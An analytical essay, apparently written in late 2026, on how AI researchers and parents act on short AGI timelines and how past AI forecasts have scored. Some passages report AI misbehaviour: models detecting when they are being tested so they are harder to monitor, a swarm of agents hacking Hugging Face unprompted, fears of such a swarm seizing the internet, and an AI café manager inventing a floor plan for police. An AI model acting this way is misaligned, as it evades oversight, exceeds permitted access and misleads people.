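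Sharon also hadn't gone back to office work, because she didn't see the point. That is a larger sacrifice than not having a college fund, though a parent of two young children may have other reasons to stay at home. Anton kept his university job. He could think, without contradicting himself, that college would be pointless by 2033 and that research on the economics of AI was worth doing in 2023.

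Joshua Clymer had taken a gap year from Columbia University, spent part of it at the Center for AI Safety, and didn't expect to go back. An officemate had left a computer science degree at Stanford because AI was developing so fast. Clymer saw a very high chance that AI would replace most jobs within two decades. That forecast alone is a poor reason to skip the last two years of a degree, because he could still have many years to use the degree. His wish to work on AI safety while he could still help prevent a catastrophe is a much stronger reason. Because he took a gap year before dropping out, he could still return if he changed his mind. Everyone Marketplace interviewed who expected an AI revolution admitted they might be wrong.

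#### Giving up equity

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and resigned two years later. When he left, he refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, although refusing could have cost him about $2 million in equity, according to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024). He estimated that this was at least 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take equity from people who refused to sign, but he couldn't count on that when he refused.

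He said he wanted the "freedom to speak up", not that money would soon be worthless. A short timeline would support either reason, because it makes an early warning more valuable and a fortune less useful. Few people would stake most of their family's wealth on a grievance against OpenAI, though a grievance might explain why he wanted to criticise it. He has since founded the AI Futures Project and used it to warn about AI, which fits the reason he gave.

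The best-known case is Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability, so "could" might mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance.

Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, and that private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to develop such systems. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not accuse either company of faking its safety work. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he expected the race to force companies to cut corners, though he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors.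 He also said that AI models now detect when someone is testing them, which makes them harder to monitor.

Anthropic employees must stay six months before any of their equity vests, or becomes theirs to keep. Coxon says he left after four months. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post that gives July as his starting date, reports that critics said he had been there for only six weeks. On either account, someone who cared mainly about the money would have stayed until the equity vested. He still owns equity in OpenAI, so he kept a financial interest in the industry, but he had criticised OpenAI just as harshly.

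Dave Karpf, who has written about technology executives' manifestos for years, was less impressed by the sacrifice. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, predicted that Coxon would probably have another well-paid job, in AI safety, within a week. That job would reduce his financial loss, but he would still have less money than if he had collected the equity before taking it.

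Coxon contacted Soares a day or two before resigning. Soares suggested that he consider organising his coworkers instead of quitting, and later said he was "super glad that he ignored my advice". They agreed that AI was extremely dangerous but disagreed about what Coxon should do, because each had to guess how colleagues and the public would react, and more precise estimates of the probability of extinction wouldn't have settled that.

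### People who kept working at AI companies

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly to Coxon within a day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that he and his colleagues really do believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one.

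His figure is consistent with saving for retirement, but it is harder to see why he stays at a company that is building the technology he fears. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a thread archived by the newsletter The Code that he works there because he hopes his research will reduce the chance of extinction. He also said that many people at AI companies desperately want to slow down, and that he had signed an open letter calling for a slowdown.

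Coxon and Hubinger could hold the same credence and both act consistently with it, because their jobs were different. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns most of its abilities from text. If he thought more capable models were dangerous, he could stop adding to the danger by leaving. Hubinger works on making models behave as their developers intend. If he left, Anthropic would still build the models, perhaps with less skilled people trying to make them safe.

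This defence is incomplete, because safer models are also easier to sell, and respected safety researchers help a company attract staff and win the trust of officials. If that helps Anthropic grow faster and its rivals feel they must keep up, Hubinger's work could speed up the race as well as reduce the danger. He would need to compare the two effects, and both are hard to measure.

#### Amodei's reasons for building

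Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN on September 13 that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed with him, according to paddo. The day before, Amodei had published an essay calling for the industry to slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei survived an early cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. He argues that refusing to build AI would either deprive people of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. Anthropic's founders therefore tried to show that a careful company could succeed commercially, hoping its competitors would then try to be careful too.

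By September 2026 Amodei had decided that this was not enough. AI progress had sped up drastically since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In July a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

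His plan has three steps:

- Outside evaluators work inside each company with the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

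Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This change is some evidence that his beliefs affect what he proposes. But as paddo observes, he and Coxon agree about the problem and disagree about the remedy. Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting technical progress, whereas Coxon had written that the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities.

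Amodei went further in a second essay on November 30, saying Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes this passage and disagrees with Amodei's view that a pause is infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants to pause research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei's promise to stop would be more informative if he had said how high the risk would have to be, or which experimental result would convince him.

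The case for Anthropic's existence depends on what would happen without it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% with Anthropic and would be 23% without it, because a less careful company would take its place. Amodei should then keep building. But if competition from Anthropic has made the other companies hurry, and the risk would be only 18% without it, he should stop, even though his company is the most careful one.

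Nobody can measure a difference of two or three percentage points in a risk like this, so Amodei has to rely on judgment. People at every other company can reason the same way. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic think no one else will act responsibly and so they must do it themselves. If people at three companies each think theirs is the most careful, at least two of those groups are wrong. Stanciuc calls the situation a trap rather than hypocrisy, because everyone sees the danger but nobody believes they can end the race by stopping alone.

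#### Salary and equity

Critics answer that people who are paid to stay tend to find reasons to stay. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he deplored, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A shorter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), adds that Amodei is very concerned, but not enough to delay the share sale. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison of the outside evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, arguing that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties.

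In 2024, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter saying that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight.

Amodei's argument could be right even though he has a financial incentive. If Anthropic lowers the risk, it does so whether or not he gets rich, and delaying the share sale might leave it without the money to keep competing. But his decision to keep building is weak evidence that building is wise, because someone in his position would probably keep building even if it were unwise.

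The same test gives different results for different parts of Hubinger's reply. An employee with equity has an obvious motive to say his company is trying its best, but much less motive to tell the public that it has no plan for aligning superintelligence. The second statement therefore deserves more weight, unless the reader thinks such admissions are a form of advertising.

### Ordinary work and family life

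In February 2024, Julia Wise, a mother of three in Boston, wrote about her family's plans in *Raising children on the eve of AI*. She says transformative AI looks increasingly likely but doesn't give a date for it. The possible futures she lists include mass death, general chaos and a utopia in which nobody lacks anything. Wallace (2025), in *The Techno Optimist's Guide to Future-Proofing Your Child*, presents Wise's essay as the first expression of a new kind of parental anxiety.

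Wise's children still go to school. She compares today's parents to a family in 1750 that trains its son as a blacksmith or shoemaker when the factories are coming. Factories took a long time to replace those trades, so a family that stopped teaching them in 1750 would have acted too early. She doesn't want to be a "crackpot" who fails to prepare her children for a fairly normal future because she wrongly expected a strange one. She accepts that she may be wrong about the timing or wrong altogether.

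School might also be the best choice if she is right. When the pandemic kept her children at home, they didn't seem happier, so she doubts that taking them out of school now would help. In many of the futures she imagines, no preparation would matter much, and in others the useful skills are too strange to predict.

She has made some small changes. In her words, the family leans toward "more grasshopper, less ant", after the fable in which the ant stores food for winter while the grasshopper sings. They travel more, even when the children miss school for it, and she tries to give more hugs. She also keeps the children away from AI chatbots for now, because she fears they could fall in love with one or end up in some other strange state of mind.

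Habit could explain part of this, since the families around her also send their children to school. But Wise had seen what the alternative was like and had considered it. Her doubt about her own forecast and the lack of a better option explain her choices well enough without assuming she was insincere.

Parents who replied to her essay drew different conclusions from similar worries:

- One had thought about it and decided that it was best not to change anything, because children who are happy at school gain friends and a sense of mastery.
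- A father of four sons aged 12 to 20 pointed out that his own job hadn't existed when he was their age, so nobody could have advised him to prepare for it.
- Another parent expected hard work to matter less as human labour lost its value, and therefore wanted to leave the children social status and a nest egg.

The last parent and the Korineks both expected AI to make ordinary careers much less valuable, but only the last parent took this as a reason to save for the children. They differed in what they thought would replace wages. The fund the Korineks didn't have was for college fees, while the other parent feared that only people who inherited property would live well.

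#### Lewis and the atomic bomb

Wise and Soares both cite C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay "On Living in an Atomic Age". Lewis wrote that if an atomic bomb was going to destroy everyone, people should be doing "sensible and human things" when it came, such as working, bathing the children or playing tennis, rather than huddling together thinking about bombs.

Wise finds the passage useful, though she thinks it neglects the need to try hard to prevent such a future. Soares stresses that need too. If the bomb comes, he told the podcast, "Let it find us lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties."

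Lewis's advice suits a person who can't affect whether the bomb falls. A shopkeeper in 1948 would have achieved nothing by lying awake, and could at least have enjoyed a game of tennis. Soares runs an organisation that tries to persuade governments, so he can do something more useful. The two pieces of advice are compatible, since someone can lobby during the day and bathe the children in the evening. One reader of Wise's essay wondered whether survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan would find Lewis's attitude badly oversimplified, and it may be harder to recommend calm once a disaster has happened.

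#### Less flattering explanations

All of these people gave reasons that fit what they did, but so do some less flattering explanations. Further facts could help to decide between them:

| Person | What they did | Another explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | Stopped saving for retirement | Habit | He would save if an employer enrolled him automatically |
| The Korineks | Opened no college fund | They could pay the fees from income | Friends who earn as much and don't expect AGI have no fund either |
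| Kokotajlo | Refused to sign OpenAI's clause | A grievance | He criticised OpenAI but ignored similar risks at other companies |
| Coxon | Left before his equity vested | He disliked the job | He soon did similar work for another AI company |
| Hubinger | Stayed at Anthropic | Salary and equity | He would stay even if he lost all influence over safety |
| Amodei | Kept building AI | Wealth and status | Anthropic drops its commitments when they threaten its lead |
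| Wise | Kept her children in school | Habit | She would refuse an alternative that made them happier |

Kokotajlo's forecasts and warnings cover the whole industry, which counts against the rival explanation in his case. For most of the others, the decisive evidence is what they would do in a situation they haven't faced. For example, outsiders will learn more about Amodei's motives the first time Anthropic has to choose between a safety commitment and its lead than they will from essays.

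### Calm warnings and the charge of marketing

Some people find the warnings hard to believe because researchers deliver them so calmly. Wennerberg complained in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (November 11, 2026) that Hubinger had reported the possibility of human extinction like "a fun little factoid". His other example was the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who had written in a long and carefully qualified post that there was maybe a 20% chance that misaligned AI would stop people from living normally within a year.

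Wennerberg accepts that both men are sincere but complains that they don't react as other people would. He says that if he thought there was a 10–50% chance of human extinction next year, he would be out of his mind. He contrasts them with the protest group Stop AI, which he says nobody would accuse of not believing in the danger. Its members have chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters and lived in homeless shelters to continue their campaign.

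His comparison makes the researchers' numbers sound worse than they are. Hubinger's 10% was for a decade. Spread evenly, that is about 1% a year, roughly the chance that an American man of about 60 will die in a given year. Most men that age stay calm about that risk, though everyone dying at once, children included, would be much worse. Shlegeris's 20% was for a single year, but it included wars and other damage that many people would survive.

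A 20% chance of disaster within a year is still like a frightening medical diagnosis. In 2023, Clymer said he felt as if he had received one and wanted to go home and hug his parents. People with serious illnesses often keep working and planning meals, and nobody concludes that they doubt their doctors. Hubinger and Shlegeris have also thought about AI risk for years, so their first shock may have passed long ago. Or they may never have felt one, like Carlsmith, who found that the arguments had convinced his head but not his gut.

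Some of the calm is probably deliberate. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). People who want officials to listen have good reason to sound measured. Wennerberg also suspects that some researchers secretly enjoy imagining the apocalypse because a battle against evil machines would be glorious. That may be true of some people, but he offers no evidence that it is true of Hubinger or Shlegeris, and it would be difficult to test.

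Some evidence suggests that calm warnings can alarm people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic after millions of people learned that leading researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction, and says that Hubinger's support made Coxon's warning far more explosive. Within five days, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, compared with 6 million for a similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024. According to paddo, the post spread so far because current employees of the companies agreed with it. That is plausible, but the Wall Street Journal had also published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted, and the summer's hacking incidents had already made people nervous.

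Other sceptics, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), suspect that AI companies talk about threats to humanity to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon anticipated this charge and wrote that his warning was not a marketing stunt.

The fullest reply came in October, in Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). Alexander considers three versions of the charge: that the companies want to hype their products, to distract people from present harms, or to get regulations that would shut out smaller competitors. He makes three arguments against these claims.

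One is that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award for their work on deep learning, have both become campaigners. Hinton worked at Google until 2023, so he is an imperfect example of an outsider, but he quit to speak out. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. If warnings of extinction were simply good for business, he would have the same reason to issue them.

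The AI companies' leaders were worried about AI before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could cooperate to avoid it. David Krueger, an academic who has worked on these risks since before OpenAI existed, told Canadian members of parliament that the idea that such warnings are a publicity stunt is demonstrably false, according to the record on openparliament.ca. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate.

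Alexander also argues that such a plot would be incredibly dumb. The reaction to Coxon's post supports him, because Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, which no AI company would want from an advertisement.

Together these arguments convincingly rebut the claim that the companies invented the danger to sell their products, but the warnings may still have commercial value. A chief executive can sincerely fear his product and still notice that its power impresses investors. Karpf accepts that the insiders believe what they say, but he thinks they are a close community who have talked one another into an extreme view, so their sincerity doesn't persuade him that they are right.

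Amodei's worries in 2013 don't rebut Karpf's complaint about the share sale either. They show that he was afraid of superintelligence before he had any equity to protect. But he drew the further conclusion that he should respond by building it himself, which he thought was the best option, during a career in which that conclusion made him very rich.

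## How past AI forecasts have scored

Sincere forecasters can still be wrong, so it helps to check their earlier forecasts against what happened. Most people who forecast AI progress over the past few years underestimated it. But nobody has a track record on AGI itself, because it hasn't arrived. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) therefore recommends scoring forecasters on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away.

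### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. But someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days and says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, yet no help to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. A good forecaster also gives higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't, a skill that *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) calls resolution.

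The Brier score measures both. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

For example, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits giving AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. OpenAI's agents produced a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026, so his Brier score on that question is (1 − 0.07)², or 0.86. If AI had failed, he would have scored 0.07², or 0.005. One bad score doesn't prove bad calibration, because events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 7% chance still happen, though only about one time in fourteen.

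Forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by reporting a probability they don't believe. Someone who believes 30% and reports 30% expects a score of 0.21. If she reports 10% or 50% instead, she expects a worse score of 0.25.

Her score depends on the question, though. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered that survey in August and September 2025. A 60% forecast scores a respectable 0.16. But a person who spread that 60% evenly over the years to 2040 would have given the first year only about 4%, and would have scored 0.92 on a question about that year alone.

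### Early predictions of human-level AI

In 1958 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took nearly forty. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within about five years, but hospitals are still hiring them.

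These failures are weaker evidence against today's predictions than they seem. AGI can first arrive only once, so every predicted date that has already passed would be wrong whether AGI is now one year away or a hundred. The failures are better evidence against confidence. Simon knew as much about AI as anyone alive, and if he had given his prediction a 20% chance, its failure would have been little reason to fault him.

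Surveys of experts have sometimes done much better than famous individuals. In 2016, 352 AI experts estimated when AI would reach various milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later checked twelve of their median dates and found six too early and six too late, so AI experts haven't always expected progress to be slower than it was. Their 90% ranges missed only once, because AI still hadn't beaten people at the video game Angry Birds. Well-calibrated ranges would miss about that often.

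Forecasters expected far slower progress in mathematics than AI has made. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054.

### The 2022 tournament

The most careful comparison of superforecasters and experts comes from a tournament in 2022, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and related trends. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what AI actually achieved:

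| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, these probabilities give the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on these four questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38.

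The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

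Trends can also change abruptly. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, rose only from 0% for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, and many people concluded that real progress would take years. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 76% in December 2024.

### Eighteen months of underestimates

In October 2026 Todd scored superforecasters, AI experts, the general public, company leaders and himself on the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too slow. These are some of the forecasts he checked:

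| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes with 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
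| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel, and his forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public. So the others missed by even more. The revenue forecast was only 10% below the July figure, but it was for a date five months later. (Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12.)

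He gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. The same amount of progress that takes a score from 2% to 4% in six months may take a score of 10% to 20% in another six, rather than to 12%.

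Todd did better on his other forecasts. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had given, including that AI could do six-hour tasks by the end of 2026, which looked on track in October. He and most other forecasters also correctly predicted that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or GDP.

#### Company leaders

Leaders of AI companies were the main group who expected too much, though Todd thinks they were only slightly too optimistic. When they promised something in six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

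In March 2025, Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that AI probably wasn't writing that much even at Anthropic. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, Anthropic put the share at 80%. Amodei was wrong about the date, but dismissing his forecast as hype would have been a bigger error.

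Some of the other forecasts were more than slightly wrong. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. But Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, was one of the few people who foresaw the breakthroughs in mathematics, a forecast Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

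### Who chose the questions

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only the one about the Olympiad gold medal had come true. The other four were Hinton's about radiologists, Amodei's about code, Musk's, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. All four forecasters had expected too much, which is the opposite of the pattern in Todd's results.

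Both records can be accurate. Predictions become famous for being bold, so a list of famous ones will contain many that were too bold. Todd mostly used survey questions about test scores and revenue, where progress has been fastest. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus was also right to forecast that no single AI system would solve more than four of his and Brundage's ten tasks by the end of 2025.

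The choice of forecasters matters as much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter about AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on most of the other tests, but slightly too optimistic about one, a collection of real software problems. Todd's panel, answering later in 2025, forecast a lower FrontierMath score for the end of 2026 than AI achieved by the end of 2025.

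Even these enthusiasts underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many had assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. They did, however, expect 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

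The forecasters did no better than chance at predicting whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. Their median probabilities of an increase were 60% for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gives the median forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26. Guessing 50% each time would have scored 0.25, and lower is better.

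### One surprise counted many times

A forecaster who guessed too low on five benchmarks may not have made five independent errors, because the same few models set the records on most benchmarks. Epoch AI also notes that scores on different tests rise together, perhaps because they reflect a common underlying ability.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be on a fast trend or a slow one. The score on a given benchmark has an 80% chance of exceeding her forecast if the trend is fast and a 40% chance if it is slow. One such surprise should raise her credence in the fast trend from 50% to 67%, and five independent surprises should raise it to 97%. If a single unexpectedly good model caused all five, her credence should rise only to about 67%.

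Revenue is a more independent test because customers have to decide that a model is worth paying for. It isn't fully independent, since companies pay for the same coding skill that raises benchmark scores.

### Short-run scores and the date of AGI

The people who have forecast benchmarks best disagree about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on the first 38 questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with people's views of long-term risks. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to outperform human workers by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later.

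Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by a decade or more about when AGI will arrive, because Erdil has less confidence than Lifland in benchmarks as a measure of how close it is. When scores rise as both expected, that doesn't show which of them is right about AGI.

The tournament will provide a more direct test in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%, though only five AI experts answered.

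#### Whether the misses call for shorter timelines

The case for shorter timelines is that many people had long timelines because they expected slow progress, and progress has been faster. Someone who thought AI wouldn't solve a great mathematical problem until the 2050s misjudged what it could do, and that mistake presumably also affected their date for AGI. Revenue strengthens the case because it shows that the models are useful outside tests.

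The opposing argument is that benchmarks saturate while jobs change slowly. A model that scores 94% on a math benchmark has little left to gain on it, but may be nowhere near able to do a mathematician's job. Dwarkesh Patel has said that models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks its results largely support him, except possibly on revenue.

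Some of the best evidence for the slow side comes from businesses that AI runs. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm whose AI manager hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but also made up a floor plan for the police and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Models also do poorly on AA-Briefcase, a test that imitates a month of messy office work. The best model fully completed a task about 3% of the time.

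These few experiments predate the summer's breakthroughs, and most new cafés run by people also fail. Wiblin thinks the models are improving at messy work, having gone "from catastrophic failure to mere failure". Nobody has a good way to tell whether they are improving faster or slower at messy work than at clean tasks. In early July, Wiblin said he was a little surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics. Two months later, OpenAI's agents produced their computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

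So the misses should change some people's timelines more than others'. A person who expected AGI late because she thought AI would struggle with hard problems should move her date considerably earlier. Someone like Erdil, who expected high scores and slow changes to jobs, has less to revise, although revenue growth should trouble him. Wiblin went through the evidence this way, counting five developments in 2026 as reasons to expect AGI sooner and one as a reason to expect it later, and moved his own date about a year earlier.

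### Correcting for a run of misses

After several misses in the same direction, a forecaster should work out which assumption was wrong and change the forecasts that depend on it. Suppose that in August 2025 she thought AGI was twelve steps away and that progress would be one step a year, so she forecast AGI in 2037. A year later, two steps are complete. If the new pace lasts, the remaining ten will take five years, and her forecast becomes 2031. If it was a one-time jump and the pace returns to one step a year, her forecast becomes 2036. She should give some weight to both possibilities.

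She should also ask whether twelve was the right number of steps. If a model can pass a test she counted as a step but still can't do the work the test was supposed to represent, more steps remain than she thought.

Suppose she uses a cruder rule and halves her estimate of the remaining time whenever AI beats one of her forecasts. The benchmark results cut her estimate from ten years to five, and the revenue figures then cut it to two and a half. But if revenue grew because the models were better than she expected, she has corrected twice for the same surprise.

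A correction can also come too late. Todd says that he had fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Anyone who adjusted his newer forecasts upward because of his August misses would have been correcting errors he no longer made. His median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may already be too high. Simple extrapolation can also go badly wrong. Wiblin calculates that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its early 2026 pace, it would equal the world's current output in early 2028.

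Forecasters as a group have already overshot once. After OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, many people shortened their timelines. 80,000 Hours reports that in the second half of 2025, forecasts moved back to later dates than before those models existed. In *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, every listed forecaster who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The chart's creator took this as a reason to expect further moves in the same direction, and to make them now. That follows the rule that you should make a revision as soon as you expect it, but the same reasoning at the end of 2025 would have pushed dates later just before these forecasters moved them earlier.

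Forecasters can also correct too little. In the summer of 2025, and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how much AI would affect society by 2040. The ten-level scale put electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. Between the surveys, experts raised their average by 0.2 levels and superforecasters by 0.4. In the second survey, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If Todd's forecast of six-hour tasks by the end of 2026 proves right, and task length keeps growing at the same rate, AI will reach eight hours in the spring of 2027.

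Large misses are a reason to widen a forecast as well as move it. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds that every group of experts has shortened its estimates in recent years and that no group seems especially reliable. The programmer could reasonably raise her 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2029 after a year like 2026. But her pension decision depends mostly on the chance that AGI is still decades away, and the benchmark results are weaker evidence about that. If Tsvi is right about the missing ideas, models could keep breaking records on today's tests for years without those ideas.

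## What a public forecast commits its author to

The programmer's forecast affects few people besides herself, but when Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project publish a date, newspapers report it and some readers base major decisions on it. Their group has kept an unusually full record of its forecasts, including the ones that went wrong, so its history is useful for working out what forecasters owe the people who rely on them.

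### How the dates moved

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018, 2030 by late 2020, and 2027 by the end of 2022, after he joined OpenAI. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021, when he assumed that people drawn to AI safety were biased toward early dates. He moved it to 2050 after underestimating benchmark scores in 2022, and to 2032 by the end of 2024.

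Since the *AI 2027* scenario came out, they have published dates for several milestones:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
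| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

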